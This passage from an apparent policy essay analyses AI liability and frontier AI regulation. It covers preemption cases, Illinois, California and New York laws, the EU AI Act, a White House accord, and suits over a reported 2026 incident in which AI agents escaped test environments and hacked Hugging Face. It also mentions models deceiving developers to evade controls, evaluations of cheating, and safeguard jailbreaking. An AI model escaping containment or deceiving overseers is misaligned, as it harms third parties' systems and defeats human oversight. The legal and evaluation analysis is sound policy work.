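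Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to treat AI standards mainly as evidence. Experts will use them to explain what a competent developer does, and victims will cite them to show that a precaution was possible. Hurwitz and Lu doubt that standards will work as safe harbours, which are rules that protect a party from liability if it has met stated conditions. A long-established custom deserves weight because it reflects what an industry has learned from accidents, whereas people are writing AI standards before many accidents have happened. Courts often defer to doctors about good medical practice, but AI engineers have no comparable licensing system and are less likely to receive that deference.

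The survey covers only reported decisions, so it leaves out the many claims that companies settle, and its sample is too small and selective to show how often complying defendants win. Hurwitz and Lu also used ChatGPT to find patterns in their case summaries and to draft the survey, which they then revised. One footnote cites a case whose name combines those of two other cases in the survey. But the *Restatements* and decisions going back to *The T.J. Hooper* also support their main finding.

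### When federal approval blocks a claim

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule called preemption. Negligence is state law, so a federal decision about a product can sometimes prevent an injured person from suing. Four Supreme Court cases about medical products show when this happens.

Under a 1976 federal law, states cannot impose safety requirements for medical devices that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a woman sued Medtronic after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker through the 510(k) route, but the Supreme Court let her suit go ahead. The FDA had found the pacemaker equivalent to earlier devices but had not required any particular design, so a jury that found the design unsafe would not have contradicted a federal requirement.

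*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a catheter that burst in a patient's artery after the device had passed premarket approval, the FDA's full safety review. Once it was approved, the manufacturer needed the agency's permission for any design change that affected safety. The Supreme Court held, eight to one, that a negligence verdict would impose a requirement different from the FDA's, and it blocked the claims. Justice Scalia reasoned that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it saved, whereas the FDA has to weigh both. The ruling did not block claims that a manufacturer had violated the FDA's requirements.

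*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) is an exception to the pattern in these two cases, where protection seemed to depend on how thoroughly officials had reviewed a product's safety. Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm to gangrene after a clinician injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug and some of it entered an artery. The label warned of this danger but did not forbid the method of injection. The FDA had approved both the drug and the label, and the agency reviews new drugs at least as closely as it reviews devices. Levine still won, because Congress had written no clause for drugs like the one for devices, and FDA regulations allowed Wyeth to strengthen the warning without waiting for permission. The Court said that Wyeth could have escaped liability with clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning, but Wyeth had no such evidence.

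Two years later, the Court reached the opposite result in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), blocking injured patients' claims against makers of generic drugs. These companies mainly have to show that their product matches the original. Federal law required them to use the same label as the original, so they could not lawfully have added the warning the patients wanted.

| Case | Federal review before sale | Clause barring different state requirements? | Result |
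|---|---|---|---|
| *Lohr* | Comparison with an older device | Yes | Claim went ahead |
| *Riegel* | Full safety review | Yes | Claim blocked |
| *Wyeth* | Full safety review | No | Claim went ahead |
| *Mensing* | Comparison with the original drug | No | Claim blocked |

A thorough review is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for protection. Courts look at what Congress wrote and whether the company could have taken the extra precaution without breaking federal law. The depth of review mattered for medical devices because only the full review tied the manufacturer to a particular design. Scalia's argument gives legislators a good reason to protect a company when competent officials have already weighed the product's risks and benefits, but no reason to do so when nobody outside the company has examined the product.

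### Proposals to shield AI developers

State legislators can also decide how much protection compliance brings. In Texas, a carmaker that met the relevant federal safety standards is presumed not liable, but Hurwitz and Lu describe a case in which the injured side could rebut this presumption by showing that a standard was inadequate. Michigan went further and for many years protected the makers of FDA-approved drugs almost completely. Its legislature repealed that rule in 2023.

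An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have given frontier developers strong protection without any official review. Its text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, defines a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model causes or materially enables. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does what would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would not be liable for such a harm if it had not caused it intentionally or recklessly and had met two conditions:

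- It had published a safety protocol and followed it until it released the model.
- It had published a report at release that summarised its risk assessments and what it did about any risks it found.

Recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead without good reason, while a careless developer may simply have failed to notice a risk that a careful one would have found. Under SB 3444, the victims of a critical harm could not have won by proving that the developer's tests were careless. The shield would have covered only the largest disasters. If a developer's carelessness led to an attack that seriously injured 99 people and did little property damage, they could all have sued for negligence. One more serious injury could have made the attack a critical harm covered by the shield.

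The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of matters such as the developer's tests, risk thresholds and cybersecurity. The bill set no minimum standard for any of them and did not require anyone to check the protocol. A developer could therefore have described a weak set of tests, run them and qualified for the bill's protection. It did not need a new protocol or report for a new model if it expected no material difference in capabilities or risk from a model it had already evaluated in a similar way. This exception resembles 510(k) clearance, except that no agency like the FDA had to review the developer's comparison.

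Under the Illinois General Assembly text, a developer with a similar protocol could also qualify for protection in two alternative ways. It could agree to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, or let a US federal agency study and evaluate its models. The federal route would at least have involved an outside evaluator, but the developer would have kept its protection whatever the agency found.

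According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), Senator Bill Cunningham filed the bill on 4 February, and two weeks later the Senate sent it to a group of members working on AI and social media. At the end of March the bill was still in committee with no recorded vote, and the committee had until 24 April to act.

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. In the bill's early form, certification would have helped a developer defend itself against claims of injury or property damage. The bill did not become law that year. An outside certificate would be better evidence of care than a protocol the developer wrote for itself. But a verifier that competes for developers' business has a reason to be lenient, and a certificate is weak evidence if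 its criteria are weak.

Supporters of liability shields can reasonably argue that developers learn what negligence law requires too late, and from juries with no expertise in AI. Under a shield, developers know in advance what to do and are protected from liability if they do it. If the required steps reduce risk, the public may gain more from developers who follow them than from the right to sue after a disaster.

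van der Merwe and colleagues accept that legislatures may make this exchange but urge them to be careful. Developers know more about their models than regulators do, and rules can quickly fall out of date. A company may also find it easier to influence one agency than courts in many states. Liability gives a developer a reason to act on a danger that the rules have missed, and a full shield removes that reason. The case for a shield is therefore only as good as the steps it requires. SB 3444 let each developer choose its own.

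Keeping liability would not solve the problem by itself. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a victim may never discover that an AI model was involved, and that courts sometimes limit liability for enormous harms. Cases can take years, and most end in settlements that create no precedent. A company also cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with $50 billion could spend $50 million to lower the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 1 in 5,000. The precaution would prevent $200 million in expected harm, but it would save the developer only $10 million in expected damages, because the developer could lose at most $50 billion. A developer that considered only its legal costs would not take the precaution.

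### Liability without fault

Some lawyers want to apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to AI. Under this rule, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. The usual example is blasting with dynamite, which can throw debris somewhere unexpected even when everyone takes proper precautions. The law treated early aviation similarly.

Duke Law professor Keith Porcaro argues for treating AI the same way in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (2026). He was writing shortly after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He reasons that safeguards for advanced models will always be imperfect, so some risk to computer systems will remain. He suggests making the company that hosts a model and the customer who uses it each liable for the full harm. Judges and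 juries would then not have to decide from the latest research which safeguards are reasonable.

Strict liability would avoid arguments about the cost of precautions and the probability of harm, which are B and P in Hand's formula. A developer could not defend itself by producing a well-kept set of safety documents, and would have to decide which precautions were worth paying for. But victims would still have to prove that the model caused their losses, and a company could not pay more than it has.

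Porcaro concedes that the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities has traditionally covered physical injury and property damage, and that courts would have to extend it to cover stolen data or financial loss. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges are reluctant to recognise new abnormally dangerous activities and usually do not apply the doctrine to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control. The doctrine therefore applies more readily to a developer testing a model on its own computers than to one whose customers run it elsewhere.

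The OpenAI incident is a weaker argument for strict liability than Porcaro suggests. Strict liability is most useful when a serious risk remains after all reasonable care, but he describes a company that tested an advanced model with few safeguards and took nearly a week to notice that it was responsible for the break-in. If he is right, ordinary negligence law could already cover much of the harm.

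### The 2026 suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general are already suing under existing liability laws. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 over ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims of negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices. Florida can therefore argue both that OpenAI was careless and that it should be liable even if it was careful.

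On 14 October, eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They rely mainly on consumer protection law. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their central allegation is that the company made unfounded claims of safety about harmful products. The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged violence and suicide and given dangerous medical advice. They also cite agents that committed computer crimes, and Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of such agents. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa also accuses the company of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions, particularly for children.

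A deception claim depends on whether the company misled people. The states suing OpenAI say it led the public to believe that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). If it did, OpenAI's records of the tests it ran would not be a complete defense, because the states could argue that the tests fell short of what it had promised. Such claims make it risky for a company to break its published safety commitments, but they also give cautious lawyers a reason to recommend promising less.

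In response, OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It also said a review of its models' misbehaviour had found nothing close to the July incident.

California's suit, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November, concentrates on the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It accuses the company of deliberately leaving out or removing safeguards during training and experiments, and of missing or ignoring signs in earlier weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it strictly controlled these tests.

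Bonta relies on two California laws. The first forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second covers public nuisance, which in California means a substantial and unreasonable interference with the rights of the community. Unlike a negligence claim, neither requires the state to show that a particular person was injured. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A court could therefore intervene before a catastrophe, though it would still have to decide how much safety testing and containment is reasonable.

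California can cite what experts had already written as evidence that the attack was foreseeable. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues illustrated negligence with a similar case, in which researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes from the company's test environment and damages machines around the world.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since July. The first point may show that the problem is hard to solve, but it would be an incomplete legal defence, because the owners in *The T.J. Hooper* could also say that other tug companies had not solved the same problem. It could even help California, since it is difficult to call a danger unforeseeable when every major lab has identified it.

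## What do current laws require frontier AI developers to show?

The laws that California used to sue OpenAI apply to every business in the state. California, New York and Illinois also have statutes specifically for frontier developers, and the EU has its own rules. How close each law comes to requiring demonstrated safety depends on what a developer must do, whether it can break the law by releasing an unsafe model even after following its own procedures, and who checks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, none of which directly limits how dangerous a model may be.

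### California's SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on AI policy. Their report was the basis for Senator Wiener's SB 53, a much narrower bill that became law in September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) called the bill "very light-touch" and noted that it did not prescribe particular standards for what developers disclose.

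California's SB 53 places most of its duties on large frontier developers, meaning those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and the risks of using its models internally.

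A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

When a large developer releases a model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and outsiders' role in them. About every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

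SB 53 does not forbid developers from releasing a dangerous model. Suppose tests show that a new model substantially helps a novice grow a pathogen. If the developer committed in its framework to withhold such a model until its safeguards pass a certain test, releasing it earlier breaks the law. But if the developer committed only to have senior managers review the results, it can legally release the model after that review, as long as it publishes an honest summary.

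SB 53 defines the framework as a set of "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a document that committed a developer to doing nothing would hardly qualify. This partly answers the objection from Americans for Responsible Innovation that a developer could publish such a policy, but a weak set of protocols would still fit the definition.

SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is the part of the law that comes closest to regulating the model itself. The ban exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that sincerely but unreasonably called its model safe would therefore break the law, and a court would have to examine the tests behind the claim. Developers can reduce this legal risk by claiming less about their models' safety.

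Nobody outside the company routinely checks whether it follows its framework. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Employees may do some of the checking. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a reasonable belief that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. This protection applies even if the company has not broken any rule.

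Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But legislators narrowed several kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, so losing control of a model counts only if someone is hurt or killed. One category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report the attack unless the agents' conduct fitted this description.

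Because of its computing threshold, SB 53 also places no duties on a developer that reaches frontier capabilities with fewer than 10^26 operations, however dangerous its model. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the law's definitions.

### The provisions New York removed

New York first passed a stronger law. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two versions. The original banned a large developer from releasing any frontier model whose release posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, from certain kinds of conduct by a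 model.

Under the original RAISE Act, a developer could have followed its safety protocol perfectly and still broken the law, because the prohibition depended on the model's risk. The final text of SB 1047 contained a similar ban. The original RAISE Act also required a yearly independent audit and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The amendments that Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the release ban and the audit with frameworks and transparency reports copied from California. They also reduced the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million and deleted the act's protections for employees who report safety concerns. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the stricter provisions never applied to anyone. Because legislators have just deleted the release ban, a court is unlikely to interpret the statute as containing one.

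In other respects the amended act is tougher than California's. Developers have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will supervise them and can write further rules, which may include "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office could therefore demand much more evidence about how developers test their models, though it probably could not stop a release on safety grounds.

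A large developer must also file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before it can build, release or run a frontier model in New York. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the statement identifies the company, its offices, certain owners and three people to contact. It contains no safety evidence, although the requirement resembles a licence. Operating without a statement can cost $1,000 a day.

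### What an Illinois auditor can conclude

Illinois restored the audit requirement when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first law to mandate independent audits of this kind. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until 2028. Its definitions of a frontier model and a catastrophic risk match California's.

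Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its "compliance with the requirements of this Section". Section 10 requires the developer to publish a framework, follow it, review it annually, report on new models and make no false statements about risk, but it does not require any model to be safe.

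The auditor must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend ways to improve compliance. SB 315 does not define "substantially" or "material". A financial auditor can ask whether an error would influence an investor's decisions, but the act provides no comparable test for a missed safety evaluation. It also does not require the auditor to reach reasonable assurance or any other stated level of confidence.

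SB 315 requires auditors to work in line with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but does not specify which body's standards apply. American accountants normally use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean the rules for auditing financial statements, and they have separate standards for reporting on other matters, such as compliance with a law. Whichever standards apply, they would cover how to gather evidence and reach a conclusion, but not the criteria for the audit, most of which come from the developer's own framework.

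Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each model on 200 questions about growing pathogens. If the model answers more than 60% correctly, the developer will add a filter and release the model once the filter blocks 95% of a set of dangerous requests. An auditor can establish that the developer ran the tests, recorded the scores honestly and installed the filter before release. These findings would show that the developer followed its framework, but not that the 200 questions measure real danger or that blocking 95% of the requests is enough.

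An audit of this kind can make a careless developer look better than a careful one, which gives developers who want a clean report a reason to promise less. If one developer promises ten weeks of outside testing and stops after eight, while another promises only an internal discussion of the risks and holds that discussion, the auditor has to report a material deviation by the first and substantial compliance by the second.

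The rule against false statements may require auditors to do more, because it is part of section 10 and they have to consider it when they audit compliance. If a developer has announced that its model poses little catastrophic risk, the auditor cannot properly confirm compliance without asking whether the developer had a reasonable basis for saying so. That could require examining the evidence about the model in depth. But an auditor could read the rule narrowly and check only that somebody had written down a reason. The first audits are more than a year away, so nobody knows which reading auditors will adopt.

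Even a narrow audit can uncover important failures. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have been given real authority. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor with access to the company's records might have found such a problem in time to fix it.

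Under SB 315, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the bill lacks several protections that Congress added to financial auditing after Enron. It does not require independent directors to choose the auditor, stop the auditor from selling the client other services, or create a body like the PCAOB to inspect auditors' work. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts on frontier model safety. Few accounting firms are likely to have this experience at present, and AI testing organisations may have it without any training in audit.

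The act lets the auditor see everything "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect secrets that would be dangerous if leaked, but they can make it harder to meet auditing standards, under which auditors should keep enough records for another professional to follow their work.

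Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Either office can ask to see the report, but section 10(d) still lets the developer keep its redactions. The state therefore relies heavily on the auditor's judgement.

A bad audit report does not stop a developer from releasing models, but the attorney general can sue over the underlying violation, for up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers might run a trial audit before 2028 to find problems early.

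SB 315 states that its duties are in addition to those under other laws, so a victim could still sue a fully compliant developer for negligence, even one with a good report. SB 3444, an Illinois bill, would instead have shielded developers who followed their own protocols.

### The EU's duty to reduce risk

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the state laws do. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which people try to make it misbehave. The developer must also report serious incidents, keep the model secure, and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks".

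The duty to mitigate a risk covers results as well as steps. A developer that ran every evaluation and left an obvious danger in place would struggle to argue that it had mitigated the risk. But Article 55 does not specify how far the developer must reduce the risk.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, adds some detail. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. The safety and security chapter requires a developer to examine four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

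For each of these, the developer must define measurable levels of risk based on what models can do, including at least one level that its model has not reached. It must explain how it uses those levels to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and why that method is sound. The decision must include a safety margin, because tests can understate a model's abilities, the model may improve later, and users may defeat its safeguards.

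Suppose a developer's highest level for biology covers models that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Its tests put a new model just below that level, but earlier tests of similar models missed abilities that users later found. With a proper margin for error, the developer should treat the new model as having reached the level.

A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. It must also send the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies its decision and describes the conditions that would invalidate the justification. Independent evaluators must test the model as well, unless it is at least as safe as an earlier one that met certain conditions, or the signatory looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

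Like the three American state laws, the Code leaves it to the developer to propose an acceptable level of risk. But it also requires the developer to defend that level to a regulator and act on the result. This is closer to demonstrated safety than anything in the state laws. Without a common threshold, though, two developers could reach different decisions about equally dangerous models.

Following the Code also does not guarantee that a signatory will be found compliant. Article 55 lets a developer rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Meeting a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity, which means the regulator must accept that the developer has met the duties the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Code creates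 no such presumption and states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A developer that uses neither must show the Commission that it has complied by other adequate means.

No harmonised standard covered Article 55 when the Code came out. The standards bodies were working on rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and were already behind schedule, so a finished standard for frontier models by late 2026 would be surprising. If one does arrive, its quality will matter a great deal, because developers could rely on it much as reactor owners rely on the NRC's regulations.

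The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through experts, and require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. It can require safeguards only if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, so it can act on a model's danger without first proving that the developer skipped a step. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission can fine only developers that acted intentionally or negligently, so reasonable care still matters to whether a developer is fined.

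The first big test of the law may concern models that had not yet reached the market. On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had already asked the companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought the law's research exemption covered such testing.

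Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model is placed on the market or put into service. This exemption seems to cover the agents if they ran on unreleased models. But Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", a word that would mean little if everything before release were exempt. A developer could answer that "development" here refers to further work on models already on sale.

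Under Article 2, the exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. That definition does not fit an accidental escape well, even one in which the agent breaks into another company's computers. The Commission would have an easier case if any of the models involved was already on the market. California's law avoids this problem because it requires a developer's framework to cover internal use.

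### The White House accord

The US has no federal law that sets comparable duties for frontier developers. Instead, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement on 29 September 2026. Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

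Companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep models from hacking other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, and so should an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent directors should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

This structure is familiar from corporate auditing, and it goes beyond Illinois law in two respects. The auditor is supposed to assess whether controls work, which is a better question than whether the company substantially followed its own document, and independent directors oversee the process. But the accord sets no level of acceptable risk, and a company could follow all of it and still release a dangerous model.

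The agreement has no means of enforcement, and Trump called it "morally binding". It could still have some legal effect. A company that falsely told the public it followed the agreement might face a deception claim like those several states have brought against OpenAI. State law would also require a developer to follow the agreement's commitments if it wrote them into its framework.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord's text allows for later laws or regulations. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI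 tools.

An earlier voluntary arrangement for government review of frontier models followed a White House meeting with leading AI companies in August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government was not publishing the rules and that smaller labs were unhappy. Without access to the rules, outsiders cannot judge what a developer has to show.

### Proposals in Washington and London

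Members of Congress have proposed binding rules, some of which would displace the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released one such draft in June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The 269-page bill would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of the leading labs twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours.

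Audits twice a year would be more frequent than Illinois's, but auditors would still reach the same limited opinion if Congress, like Illinois, let each developer write its own criteria. SB 315 lets developers comply through a future federal system if that system includes independent audits at least as strict as Illinois's. A federal law that overrode state law would remove that condition.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a more ambitious draft, in which Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, again in exchange for overriding state laws. This power would be a large change, since no American official can now keep a frontier model off the market on the ground that its developer has not shown it to be safe. The size of the change would depend on whether officials had to prove a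 model unsafe or developers had to prove it safe.

In *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, Restrepo (2026) writes that another House bill, H.R. 9925, could create the first comprehensive system of federal oversight for frontier AI. None of these proposals looked close to passing. Duball reported at the end of September that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse.

In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* in November 2026. The report discusses safety evidence before release and a duty to prevent harm. Evidence before release would come at the same stage as a drug company's application to the FDA, but it would amount to demonstrated safety only if somebody had the power to reject inadequate evidence and block the release. A duty to prevent harm, taken literally, is stricter than negligence,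 because a developer could breach it after taking every sensible precaution. Courts might soften it into a duty to take reasonable steps. The government does not have to accept the committee's recommendations.

The table compares the laws in force or already enacted with the White House accord.

| Law or agreement | Main duties | Can a developer breach it by releasing an unsafe model after following its own procedures? | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
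|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish and follow a framework; report test results and incidents | Generally no, unless it makes unreasonable claims about the risk | State attorney general; no required audit | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | Generally no, since legislators removed the release ban | New state office and attorney general; no required audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
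| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027; framework and audits from 2028) | Much the same, plus a yearly audit | Generally no, unless it makes unreasonable claims about the risk | Auditor that the developer hires; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (enforceable since August 2026) | Evaluate models; assess and mitigate systemic risks | Yes, if it has not adequately mitigated the risk | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
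| White House accord (signed September 2026) | Internal controls, internal and outside checks, board oversight | No | Auditor or evaluator from outside the company; its directors | None |

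## What do safety tests of frontier AI models establish?

California, New York and Illinois let each developer choose its own safety tests and then hold the developer to them. This protects the public only if a model that passes the tests is likely to be safe. Boeing's test of the 777's wings predicted safety in service well, but its simulator test of MCAS predicted it poorly. Most tests of AI models are more like the simulator test.

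### What evaluators look for

In a dangerous capability evaluation, evaluators test whether a model can do something that would help cause a catastrophe, such as breaking into a protected network or guiding a novice through work with a pathogen. They often switch off the model's safeguards first, to learn what it could do for someone who got past them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 systems in fields including cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

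A behavioural evaluation tests what a model tends to do. For example, an evaluator might give the model a task it can complete only by cheating, and see whether it cheats or reports the problem.

Evaluators also test safeguards by trying to misuse the model themselves. They usually succeed eventually, so the useful result is how much effort they needed. In one comparison, the time AISI's experts took to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between one model generation and the next. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement, but adds that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way.

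Tests like these are good at revealing dangerous abilities. A model that breaks into a realistic test network clearly has the ability to do so, and no statistical argument is needed. Tests are also good for comparing models, since a developer can give two models the same task and learn which is more capable without knowing what score would be dangerous. A low score can also be reassuring, because a model that cannot follow a simple laboratory protocol, even with expert help, is very unlikely to guide a novice through a difficult one. This reassurance disappears as models improve, and the best models now do well on much harder tasks.

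### From threat to release

Developers publish their test results in a document called a system card. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November 2026, covers subjects including biological threats, cyberattacks, influence campaigns and the model's resistance to misuse (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2.

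The card also covers the risk that AI will speed up AI research, so that new capabilities could arrive faster than anyone can build safeguards for them. One way to detect a speed-up is to measure how fast successive models improve. Anthropic combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called AECI. If the scores of its best models used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 20, the rate of progress has doubled by this measure.

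Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this threat. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company acknowledged in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but estimated that the speedup was less than double. On 10 November, the day after it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it did not withdraw the model. It based the statement on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models.

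Getting from the threat to a decision therefore took judgement as well as measurement. People had to judge whether benchmark scores were a fair measure of research progress and decide what the company should do once it reached the threshold.

### A thousand clean answers

Suppose a developer tests its model on 1,000 requests sampled at random from normal use, and the model gives no harmful answers. By the rule of three, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful answers is below about 0.3%. A rate just under that limit would still produce about 300,000 harmful answers in 100 million requests. To lower the limit to one in 100 million, the developer would need to test about 300 million requests without getting a harmful answer.

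The 0.3% limit assumes that the person or program grading the answers recognises every harmful one. If the grader misses half of them, 1,000 trials provide only as much evidence as 500 perfectly graded trials, and the limit doubles to 0.6%.

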